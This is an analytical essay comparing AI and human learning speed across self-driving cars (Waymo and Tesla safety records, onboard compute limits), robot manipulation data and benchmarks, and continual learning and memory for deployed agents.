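Knoche's own explanation is that the network has to fit inside the car. Tesla's deployed Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, before allowing for intermediate results and the rest of the driving software. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, or 4,700 for each of those parameters. A typical server for a leading language model has about 70 times as much memory as the car.

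If driving follows a scaling law like the one for language, a network of fixed size has a minimum error that no amount of data can remove. More driving data brings its error closer to that minimum, but each improvement takes many more miles than the last. Knoche infers that the car's computer limits how reliable Tesla and Waymo can become, and that solving self-driving completely might require better hardware.

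With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a language network with one parameter per synapse would need about 600 billion tokens to match a 32-billion-parameter network trained on unlimited text. So a small network close to its limit can need almost any multiple of the data that a bigger one needs to perform equally well. But 600 billion tokens is still more than 2,000 times the language a person takes in by the age of seventeen. If driving is similar, a bigger network could need far less data than the car's network does and still not learn as quickly as a teenager.

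It is less clear whether driving is similar. Waymo says its larger models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, which supports Knoche's assumption, but its post doesn't give the constants needed to work out the limit for a network that fits in a car. Waymo also eases the problem by training a large "teacher" network, then using it to train a smaller "student" that can run on board. Kim and colleagues used much the same method to keep most of an ensemble's benefit.

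The size of the onboard network may not be the main obstacle. Driving uses only part of the brain, and people can hold a conversation while doing it, so comparing the network with every synapse exaggerates the difference. Waymo's crash record suggests that software running in a car can already drive more safely than most people, although Waymo's cars may have more memory than Tesla's and also use lidar, radar and detailed maps.

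The best test would be in a data centre, where the 16-gigabyte limit doesn't apply. If size were the whole explanation, a company could train an enormous network there to drive from a few hundred hours of experience, even if the network were too large to run in a car. Waymo's teacher networks are a step in that direction, but the company doesn't report that they learn from anywhere near that little experience.

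### Eighteen years, then thirty hours

Byrnes agrees that a teenager's earlier life should count, and proposes a comparison in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds such as Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books. It then gets 30 hours in real cars with very little instruction. Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, somebody would already have used it. Using such an algorithm would have been "way way way easier" than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

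The commercial incentive makes this argument stronger. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February, and the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion between July and September (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). A business in that position would welcome a cheaper way to teach a car to drive. But the argument shows only that nobody has found such a method yet, and someone could find one suddenly.

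Knoche replies that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari agent that plans inside a learned world model, could plausibly learn to drive as well as a person. It would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware, about two years of varied real driving, and perhaps some familiar techniques for getting more out of the data. Knoche gives this about a 60 per cent chance of working.

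Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times Byrnes's limit, so even if the guess is right, the system wouldn't meet the challenge. Nobody has built such a system, but it would still be remarkable. It would have learned to drive from scratch in about a fifth of a sixteen-year-old's waking hours, not counting its imagined practice.

Knoche accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for training a world model whose knowledge carries over to new situations, but disagrees with Byrnes about how much computing power those ideas would save. Byrnes rejects in advance the objections that a system that learns like a human exists in principle but would be too big for a car or too expensive to train. Knoche thinks the size of the car's computer is a major part of the problem and expects humanlike learning to take more computing power, so it wouldn't be an easy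 solution.

Parts of Byrnes's recipe are already in use. Genie 3 learned from general video before it learned about roads, and Waymo uses vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text, to help with scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. Waymo has added general training to its driving data and maps without replacing most of the driving data. It also keeps a separate safety system that checks every path the software proposes and can block it.

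### Safer than most drivers

In September, Waymo (2026) published a comparison of its cars with human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It covers 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. They had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists.

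Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. That implies about 185 crashes for Waymo (0.7 per million miles) and about 1,026 for human drivers (3.8 per million miles). The previous update from Waymo (2026), in June, covered 220 million miles and showed almost the same reductions.

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. He also points out that remote staff can help a car that runs into problems. The safety record therefore reflects both the cars and their human support, though it would be hard to explain such a large reduction in crashes by occasional remote help.

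Tesla's record is harder to interpret. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Experts object that Tesla counts crashes differently from the federal safety agency. The FSD cars also had a person watching the road. By February, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, roughly four times the average human rate, according to Sina Auto (新浪汽车).

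Elon Musk had said that Tesla would need about 10 billion miles of data to drive safely without supervision. Four months after Tesla passed that mark, its robotaxis had driven only 1 million unsupervised miles in total (Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December, but some of these may have been supervised (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Waymo has driven at least thirty times as far without a driver, with less than a fiftieth of Tesla's supervised total. Sensors, maps and engineering evidently matter more than the number of miles.

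Waymo has worked around the gap in learning speed without closing it. Every car runs the same software, so the whole fleet benefits from more experience than any person could collect. The fleet drives 6 million miles a week, or nearly seven human driving lifetimes.

### New cities and closed lanes

A person who moves to Tampa can drive there the same day. Waymo announced its plans for the city in November 2025 and launched its service a little over nine months later, on 1 September 2026, according to the dates in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). It opened the service to everyone in mid-October.

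The cars weren't necessarily learning for all that time, because Waymo also has to map the streets, test the cars and set up a local operation. Since it can prepare many places at once, it went from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 cities by the end of October, with another 15 listed as next. Waymo expects its world model to help with this expansion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

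Waymo compares its maps to a memory that frees the onboard computer to handle whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The maps are least useful where the road has changed since the last update, and Waymo's cars have had trouble in such places. In May, after its cars entered construction zones on freeways, Waymo paused freeway rides and made corrections, then began restoring the rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing the traffic.

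California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing with specialists at the wheel. The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't appear in its injury-crash figures. But construction zones are common, and Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes six months after the first restriction, whereas most people learn to stay out of a closed lane from a single explanation.

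## Robots and physical skill

A driver controls a car with a steering wheel and two pedals and tries not to hit anything, whereas a robot that folds laundry has to control every joint in its arms and must touch objects to do its job. Robots are therefore the main test of the claim that people can act in the world in far more ways than machines can.

### What an arm can do

A robot arm usually has at least six joints, because it takes three numbers to say where a hand is and three more to say which way it points. A simple gripper adds a seventh number, for how far it is open. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence that mostly controls robots with two such arms, so each command consists of 14 numbers. Most of the robots receive 50 commands a second. Rounding each number to one of 100 levels gives

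possible commands = 100^14 = 10^28

possible sequences in one second = (10^28)^50 = 10^1,400

The first figure is a hundred times the number of actions available to a StarCraft II player at each step. A human hand can move in more than 20 independent ways, and replacing the grippers with two such hands would raise that figure to about 10^104.

These numbers don't measure how hard a task is. With 1,000 levels instead of 100, the two arms would have 10^42 possible commands, but the robot would be the same. Most of the extra commands would differ by too little to see, and most of the sequences would only make the arms shake. π0.7 doesn't search through them. It starts with random numbers for the next second of movement and adjusts them all together in five steps until they form a plausible motion. It carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then plans again.

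Waving and picking up a wine glass use the same joints, but an error of a centimetre matters only with the glass. Once the hand touches something, the result also depends on how hard it presses, how slippery the surface is and whether the object bends. People can feel a glass start to slip and tighten their grip. π0.7 has to detect a slip from camera images and joint positions. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, the company Figure has added touch sensors to its humanoid robot's fingertips and cameras to its palms, and one network controls everything from the legs to the individual fingers.

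Simple grippers give a robot a smaller action space, but this rules out fewer household jobs than one might expect, as long as the robot can use them well. Robots running π0.7 have used such grippers to make espresso, peel vegetables, fold laundry and replace the bag in a rubbish bin.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of how much training data robots lack comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. Training a robot in the same way requires video combined with the robot's motor commands. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of data and had taken a little under a year to gather.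 At that rate, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take about 100,000 years.

Someone who read 240 words a minute without stopping would get through 12.6 trillion words, or about 17 trillion tokens, in 100,000 years. That is a realistic training set size for a large model of the time, and Llama 4 Scout's training set would take more than twice as long to read.

It is much less clear that a robot needs the same number of hours. An hour of reading at that speed contains about 19,000 tokens, while an hour of robot work contains 180,000 commands as well as video, most of it repetitive. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than chatbots because physical work is more complex, but he gives no way to calculate how much. His estimate also compares robots with chatbots, not with people. The estimated 100,000 years is nearly 9,000 times as long as a seventeen-year-old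 has been awake.

The figure also leaves out what a robot can learn from other sources. π0.7 began as the pretrained model Gemma 3, so it didn't need robot data to learn what a fridge is. And hours are a poor measure of how varied the data is. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, the model became much worse at unfamiliar tasks, while removing a random fifth did far less damage.

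Finally, the 100,000-year estimate holds only if nobody collects data any faster. In September 2026 Figure was recording about 35 minutes of human activity every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report. At that rate, 2,100 years of data per year, Figure would reach Goldberg's total in 48 years, or in five or six if the rate doubled annually. But these recordings show people and contain no motor commands, so Goldberg wouldn't count them.

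### Robots that earn their data

Goldberg's remedy is to build robots that are good enough to sell and let them collect data as they work. Engineers can build them with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which divides a job into parts and uses geometry and physics to solve each one. For example, one part might locate a parcel, another calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper to it, and a third plan a path that doesn't hit anything. Engineers can test each part and replace it without changing the others.

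Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, sells parcel-sorting machines that combine this kind of engineering with learned models. A few times an hour they drop a parcel and a person helps. Over four years the machines together sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years of data. The company used the data to improve the sorting and then to develop a machine that stacks parcels, which is a different skill. Goldberg calls this cycle a data flywheel and cites Waymo's robotaxis as another example.

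Ambi's figures come to about seven seconds of data per parcel. Collecting 22 years of data in four years is equivalent to running five or six robots nonstop, so one company's machines are far from filling the gap. A fleet of 10,000 would need a decade to collect 100,000 years of data. Even then, most of it would show robots doing nearly the same task with different parcels, and the experiment with π0.7 suggests that a general-purpose robot needs varied tasks most. Goldberg plans to move outwards from each skill to similar ones, but getting from parcels to kitchens this way could take a long time.

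Goldberg expects models trained on data to overtake engineering eventually, and his argument is about how to pay for the years until then. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that humanoid surgeons and butlers wouldn't arrive within ten years.

### Code or data

In May 2025 Goldberg moderated a debate in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics and automation. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the arguments.

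Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued in favor of data. Rus said that equations work well in controlled surroundings but their assumptions fail elsewhere, and that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry. Her laboratory records volunteers cooking, including their gaze and fingertip pressure, so that robots can learn what to do when an ingredient slips. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. With more demonstrations, it began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program.

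Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them, systems may work for a time and then suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Billard pointed out that language models could learn from text on the internet, while robotics has little real data, limited simulations and endlessly varied tasks. Park argued that engineers already know a lot about motion and force from physics and biology, which a network would otherwise have to learn from examples, and that good models can also show which data to collect.

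Animesh Garg of the Georgia Institute of Technology favoured combining data with models based on physics. He gave examples of robots trained on raw data that failed in unusual situations that a physics-based model could have predicted.

The two sides are closer in practice than the debate suggests. π0.7 learns its movements from data, but a conventional controller turns its output into motor forces. Tedrake also conceded that pretrained language models aren't enough by themselves, because robots need to sense force and touch. Laundry was a good example for Rus to choose, since learned models could already fold it, as Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) noted a month before the debate. Kaelbling's objection still stands, because even the best learned models fail far too often for work where a mistake is dangerous.

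### Where the data could come from

In teleoperation, a person remotely moves a robot through a task while a computer records the robot's cameras and joints. The recordings match what the robot can do, but every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching and that only some of the recordings are good enough to use. To make use of poorer recordings, Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, then asked the trained model for fast, high-quality work. With these labels, the model kept getting better at folding laundry as they added poorer recordings, whereas without the labels it could get worse.

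Video of people is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of it, but says that software can't yet recover finger movements from two-dimensional images precisely enough. Companies now pay people to wear cameras instead, so that the video shows a task from the worker's point of view. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year on filming chores. If it spent the full amount and kept recording at September's rate all year, each hour of video would cost about $54.

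Handheld and wearable grippers are a compromise. In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024), people carried out tasks with a portable gripper like a robot's, so a robot's gripper can copy the recorded movements. The startup Generalist AI collected more than 500,000 hours of data with a similar device for its model GEN-1, and Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours from 1,700 kinds of location.

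| Source | Example of volume | What each hour requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | 23,500 hours for Nvidia's GR00T 2 | A robot and an operator | Clumsy, with little sense of touch |
| Video of people | 403,000 hours for GR00T 2 | A person with a camera | No forces or motor commands |
| Wearable or handheld grippers | Over 500,000 hours for GEN-1 | A person with the device | Nothing about the robot's own joints |
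| Simulation | 200,000 copies at once for Figure's walking controller | Computing power | Unreliable when objects touch |
| Robots at work | 190,000 hours from Ambi's machines | A paying customer | Narrow range of tasks |

Researchers disagree about how far recordings of people can replace recordings of robots. In Davison, *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Hao-Shu Fang of the University of Maryland proposes using sensors to record people's everyday work, because people handle objects all day and nobody keeps the data. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise a large shared collection of robot data, replies that models will still need a lot of robot data for fine control. Like Goldberg, he expects the cost of that data to fall once robots do paid work.

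The 2026 results mostly support Fang's view. GEN-1 was pretrained without robot data and needed only about an hour of it to learn a task. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports that a system called HumanEgo learned four tasks from 30 minutes of human video each, with an average success rate of 92.5 per cent. It did 41 per cent better than a system trained on the same amount of data from remote operation. Pertsch's point still holds in a weaker form, since most of these systems need some robot data, though much less of it.

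### Why walking transfers better than handling

Figure trained its robot's balance and walking controller entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 copies running at once, and then used it directly on real robots. The copies practised under varied conditions, a method called domain randomisation. If engineers vary things like friction and weight widely enough, real conditions fall within the range the controller has practised in. Goldberg says simulation works for walking, flying and even backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects.

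One reason is that a gripper has to choose how hard to squeeze. If it presses on a glass from both sides with force F, it can hold the glass as long as

2 × μ × F ≥ W

where W is the weight of the glass and μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A 400-gram glass of water weighs about 4 newtons. If μ is 0.5, the gripper has to squeeze with at least 4 newtons, and if condensation lowers μ to 0.25, it needs 8. A robot that had learned in simulation to use 5 newtons would drop the wet glass. Randomising the friction might teach it to squeeze with 10 newtons every time, but then it would crush a paper cup.

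A walking robot doesn't face this choice, because its own weight presses its feet to the floor. Engineers can also measure the robot's body accurately, and it stays the same at every step, while a household contains thousands of objects that nobody has measured. If a foot slides a little, the next step can correct it, but a robot that drops and breaks a glass can't undo the mistake.

Simulators also model physical contact poorly. Fingertips and objects bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic roughness that nobody can measure for every surface. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A dishwashing robot has no simulator comparable to the perfect one AlphaStar had.

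A robot can instead learn the effects of contact from recordings. Nvidia's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, predicts the next video frames and the robot's movements together. According to the Chinese news report *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), when it inserts a part into a slot, for example, it predicts both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. Predicting video also lets it learn from video of people, which shows the results of actions but not the motor commands.

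### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A model with the same design and task training, but no pretraining on recordings of people, succeeded in 9 per cent. This is strong evidence that a robot can learn from watching people.

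Figure called the test "zero-shot", meaning without prior practice, although the robot had learned all three chores elsewhere and only the homes and objects were new. But Figure also scored the test strictly. To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety even once. If it succeeded 56 per cent of the time with 14 toys, it must have handled each toy correctly about 96 per cent of the time. To finish the whole job 99 times out of 100, it would need to handle each toy correctly 99.93 per cent of the time. A robot that looks competent in a short video can therefore still be unreliable over a whole chore.

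It is also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

π0.7 has similar limits. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 per cent for tasks in its training data and range from 60 to 80 per cent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They admit that with so much data they can't always tell which tasks are really new. For longer jobs, a person can coach the model in words. It had no robot recordings of loading an air fryer, for instance, but could do it when someone told it to open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato and so on. The researchers then used these instructions to train a second model to give them, and the robot could do the job alone, without anyone having to demonstrate a single movement.

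### How much practice a new task takes

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* explains that in November 2025 the company used 5.6 hours of data to train its earlier model, GEN-0, for new tasks. By April 2026, GEN-1 needed about one hour. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that GEN-1 succeeded 99 per cent of the time on certain tasks, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0, and worked up to three times faster. These tasks were fairly simple, and the company acknowledges that GEN-1 can't do everything and that some jobs need a success rate above 99 per cent.

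Nvidia's result from November is the most striking because it covers 50 tasks that were new to the robot. GR00T 2 succeeded 40 per cent of the time without any demonstration and 95 per cent after five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes in total. The practice needed for a new task fell from hours to minutes within a year, although the companies chose different tasks.

Generalist AI's GEN-1.5, from August, can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, using in-context learning. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with the banana. Given a dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks on, then tipped them into the bowl. The demonstration shows the robot which of its existing skills to use, but a few seconds is too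 short to teach it how to grip things. The company compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it almost knows.

Patel's claim that pretrained models learn their next skill slowly is therefore out of date for short tasks like these. The gap in prior experience between model and human is also smaller than in language. GR00T 2's recordings total about 436,000 hours, roughly four times as long as a seventeen-year-old has been awake and 27 times as long as a four-year-old has, though this leaves out whatever the model had learned from other sources. For leading language models, the ratio to a seventeen-year-old is at least 100,000. GR00T 2 assembled each of three kinds of toy in at least 97 of 100 attempts, which a four-year-old can't match, but a four-year-old will try almost anything in an unfamiliar house without five demonstrations.

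General-purpose language models have started to control robots too. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 per cent on a robot test called RoboLab-120, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a different test with two-armed tasks, according to 易. Their main weakness is speed. Astra took 18.56 seconds for each decision, which may be fast enough to choose which drawer to open but is far too slow to catch a slipping glass. The fast version of GR00T 2 took about an eighth of a second. GR00T 2 can already work under a reasoning model that plans the job and checks the results.

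### The same robot with a person in control

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that robots are held back by how AI learns, not by their hardware. A person can learn to operate any humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours, so the hardware must be capable of far more than AI can do with it. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence makes the same argument and says that remotely operated robots could clean a whole house more than a decade ago.

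Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 directly with ten people who folded T-shirts by remote control, using a pair of large industrial arms. The people had an average of 375 hours of experience with various robots, but none had folded a shirt with this one, and they got no practice. They made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives that figure, so a detail must be missing. π0.7 had learned to fold shirts only with smaller, lighter arms, and it succeeded 80 per cent of the time. It changed its technique with the new robot, gripping the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms.

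This confirms that the robot can fold a shirt, but it doesn't fit the rest of Patel's argument. Most people can fold a T-shirt by hand nearly every time. If experts succeed only 80 per cent of the time when operating the robot, most of the shortfall on this task comes from the arms and the controls, and the model is no worse than a person at adapting to them. Patel's claim about beginners also remains untested, since all ten operators were among the company's most experienced.

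T-shirts are a favourable case for the model because Physical Intelligence has recorded a lot of laundry. π0.7 needed coaching with the air fryer, whereas an experienced operator would presumably have known what to do at once. The learner probably still accounts for most of the gap in unfamiliar or open-ended work. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes a model that can control two-armed robots that are new to it, so adapting to an unfamiliar body may be the part of the problem developers are solving fastest.

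Remote operation also has limits as a test. If a person succeeds, the robot's body must be capable of the task, but a person may fail because they can't feel the object, and a model with access to fingertip sensors might do better with the same hand. The most useful experiment would be to have skilled operators control Figure's robot in the same 30 homes. If they completed 95 per cent of the chores, most of Helix 2.5's failures would be due to the model, and if they completed 60 per cent, Figure would need to build a better robot.

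## Learning on the job and doing research

Robots now need only minutes of practice to learn a short new task. Most jobs involve much larger skills, which people build over months by noticing their mistakes and remembering what worked. These larger skills are a better test of Patel's claim, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that pretrained models are slow to learn their next skill.

### What one more skill costs

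Patel's argument is based on how AI companies train their models. After pretraining, a model learns a new kind of work largely by reinforcement learning on practice tasks. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes many answers to the same problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO tries each problem hundreds or thousands of times. Companies also give the model far more problems than a student gets.

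The method works only if some of the answers are right. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a task. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.1 per cent

With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, the result is 63 per cent. Companies pay for the worked examples Patel describes because these examples raise the model's chance of success enough for practice to be useful. They come from hundreds of experts per skill, and the industry that supplies the examples earns billions of dollars a year.

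These figures show what companies spend, which may be more than a model needs. A company selling a legal assistant wants it to handle every kind of contract, while a young lawyer can specialise. Patel doesn't say how well a model would do with a tenth of the examples. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment, better use of the data reduced the amount needed by an estimated factor of 17.5, which suggests that companies could manage with much less data.

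### What a session teaches, and what is lost

Models learn much faster through in-context learning. One worked example or one reading of a manual can be enough for a model to use unfamiliar software. In an earlier post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described writing an essay with a language model, one passage at a time. The model's early suggestions were bad, so Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. Its next suggestions were good, but it lost everything it had learned about Patel's style when the session ended.

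A user can save notes for the next session, but Patel doubts that notes can preserve this kind of knowledge. It would be like teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and having the next one play from notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn this way, however good the notes were. Patel had trouble even in programming, where most of the work is already text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid improvements they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reasons for them.

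*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, similarly describes models as always being in "their first hour on the job". It also suggests that examples in a prompt may only help a model recall ideas from its training, because models at the time couldn't solve ARC-AGI puzzles. Models have since learned the rules of unfamiliar games within a session, so that evidence is out of date.

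Reading the instructions isn't always enough for an agent to do a job well, though. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a test in which an agent serves customers of a simulated bank and has to follow the bank's policies. Even with the relevant documents in the prompt, the best published results were only about 40 per cent.

### Five chess players

Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), taught people and language models the same new facts. They made up rankings of how well five famous people played chess. One learner's ranking might be Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Elvis Presley, Roosevelt. The learner saw statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", marked each one true or false and then saw the right answer.

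Seventy-two people went through eight statements 20 times, then judged 40 statements without feedback. Some of the 40 reversed what they had learned ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln"), and others required them to combine facts ("Lincoln is better than Kennedy").

Three models, each with about 70 billion parameters, learned the statements both by fine-tuning (further training that changes the parameters) and by in-context learning (with the statements and answers in the prompt).

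| | People | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions needed to pass 90% | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Final score on the eight statements | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Test score, Einstein ranked above Presley | 90% | 79% | Between the other two |
| Test score, Presley ranked above Einstein | 86% | 73% | Between the other two |

Fine-tuning took 3.5 times as many repetitions as people needed, far below the factor of thousands in Patel's comparisons. Han and McClelland tried only a few training settings, so better ones might narrow the gap further. But the facts were very simple, and the gap might be larger for learning a whole profession.

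The learners differed more in what they could do with the facts. The fine-tuned models remembered all eight statements perfectly but did no better than guessing when the statements were reversed. Their test scores look better because a fifth of the test repeated statements they had already learned. The human scores also look better than they should, because they leave out the 18 people who hadn't learned the statements well enough.

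More than half of the remaining people said they had kept the whole ranking in mind while learning, without being told to. People who used the ranking scored about ten percentage points higher than those who remembered the statements separately. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models the ranking as a single line in its prompt, it answered almost perfectly, so it could use the ranking but hadn't worked it out itself.

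The models date from 2024, and a current reasoning model would probably write down the ranking straight away, as GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of its games. The weakness of fine-tuning may last longer, because it comes from how training stores facts. This weakness matters for learning on the job, since an agent that can't build on facts stored in its parameters has to keep them in its prompt.

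### Agents that keep notes

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes continual learning with a formula:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and s for what the harness stores outside them, such as notes and reusable procedures. The latest experience is e, and U is the method that turns experience into changes to θ or s. Companies rarely change θ in an agent that is already at work, because retraining is expensive, requires new safety tests and can overwrite what the model already knew. Researchers have known about this overwriting, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Most deployed agents can therefore learn only by changing s.

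Tablan and colleagues, who work for The Memory Company, tested this method at the simulated bank using the company's own memory system. An agent tried 97 tasks four times each, and after each attempt it could save a short rule about what to do in that situation. Mistral Large, an open model, solved 1.6 times as many tasks with memory as without it when it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times as many when it also saw the correct solution after each failure. Corrections raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

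This shows that notes help, but also that the agent learned much less than it could have from repeating the same tasks after seeing the answers. If Sonnet 5 had started at 24.8 per cent and never failed a task again after being corrected on it, it would have averaged about 81 per cent over the four attempts.

Notes can also do harm when an agent applies them to the wrong problem. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that learns a rule for one kind of bug, stores it in a shared memory and then retrieves it while fixing a different kind.

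*Continual Learning Exam* measures learning over a series of related assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for jobs in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of all levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Feedback and a second try after each failure raised the typical agent's score by only 5.3 points.

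These scores reflect the difficulty of the assignments as well as how well the agents learn. An agent with a fixed 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached would finish 24 per cent of the tasks (0.75^5) and pass 46 per cent of the levels, almost the same as the best agent. The small gain from feedback is better evidence of poor learning, because the agents had just read what was wrong with their work.

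*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares agents with students who played unfamiliar games over several rounds. After their score fell, the best students set a personal record in the next round 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the agents. The students varied their moves more, while the agents tended to repeat what had worked. But Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best student in two of the games, and in one of them some students had stopped testing new ideas in later rounds.

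The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that agents still can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments. The experiments mostly support this, but they also show that agents can learn something useful from a single correction.

### When slow learning pays

A company can often afford a model that learns slowly, because every copy can use what it learned. If training a person for a job costs C, a model needs k times as much training, and n copies share the result, the cost per copy is

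k × C / n

Suppose training a person costs $20,000, and a model needs a thousand times as much training at the same price per hour. Training the model then costs $20 million, or $20 per copy if a million copies share it. The cost per copy equals the cost of training a person at 1,000 copies, or at fewer if an hour of practice costs less for the model than for a person.

| Kind of work | Copies that can use the skill | Training cost per copy |
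|---|---|---|
| Common office work | 1,000,000 | $20 |
| A rare speciality | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| One company's own procedures | 20 | $1 million |

Common work is therefore easy to automate this way, but automating a skill that only one company needs may never repay the cost. Industrial robot programming is an example of rare work, because engineers use niche languages specific to particular manufacturers. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied a small or medium-sized company that tried AI agents for this work. The results improved as engineers learned to use the agent and adapted it to their field. Experience with AI helped more than experience with robots. People thus did much of the learning on the job, and the company had to pay for their time.

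Retraining can be too slow for fast-changing work even when it is cheap. In this example, retraining a million copies every month would cost only $240 per copy a year. But if the rules change every month and it takes three months to hire experts, collect examples and train the model, the model will always be out of date, however many copies there are.

Long projects also provide little feedback. Success or failure at a whole task gives a model about one bit of information, as a win or a loss did for AlphaStar. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that learning this way is tolerable when a task takes a minute but very slow when it takes a month. The usual remedy is to divide a project into small tasks. But a person who finishes one part of a software project understands the rest of it better, and this benefit disappears if a separate agent does each part and then loses its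 memory.

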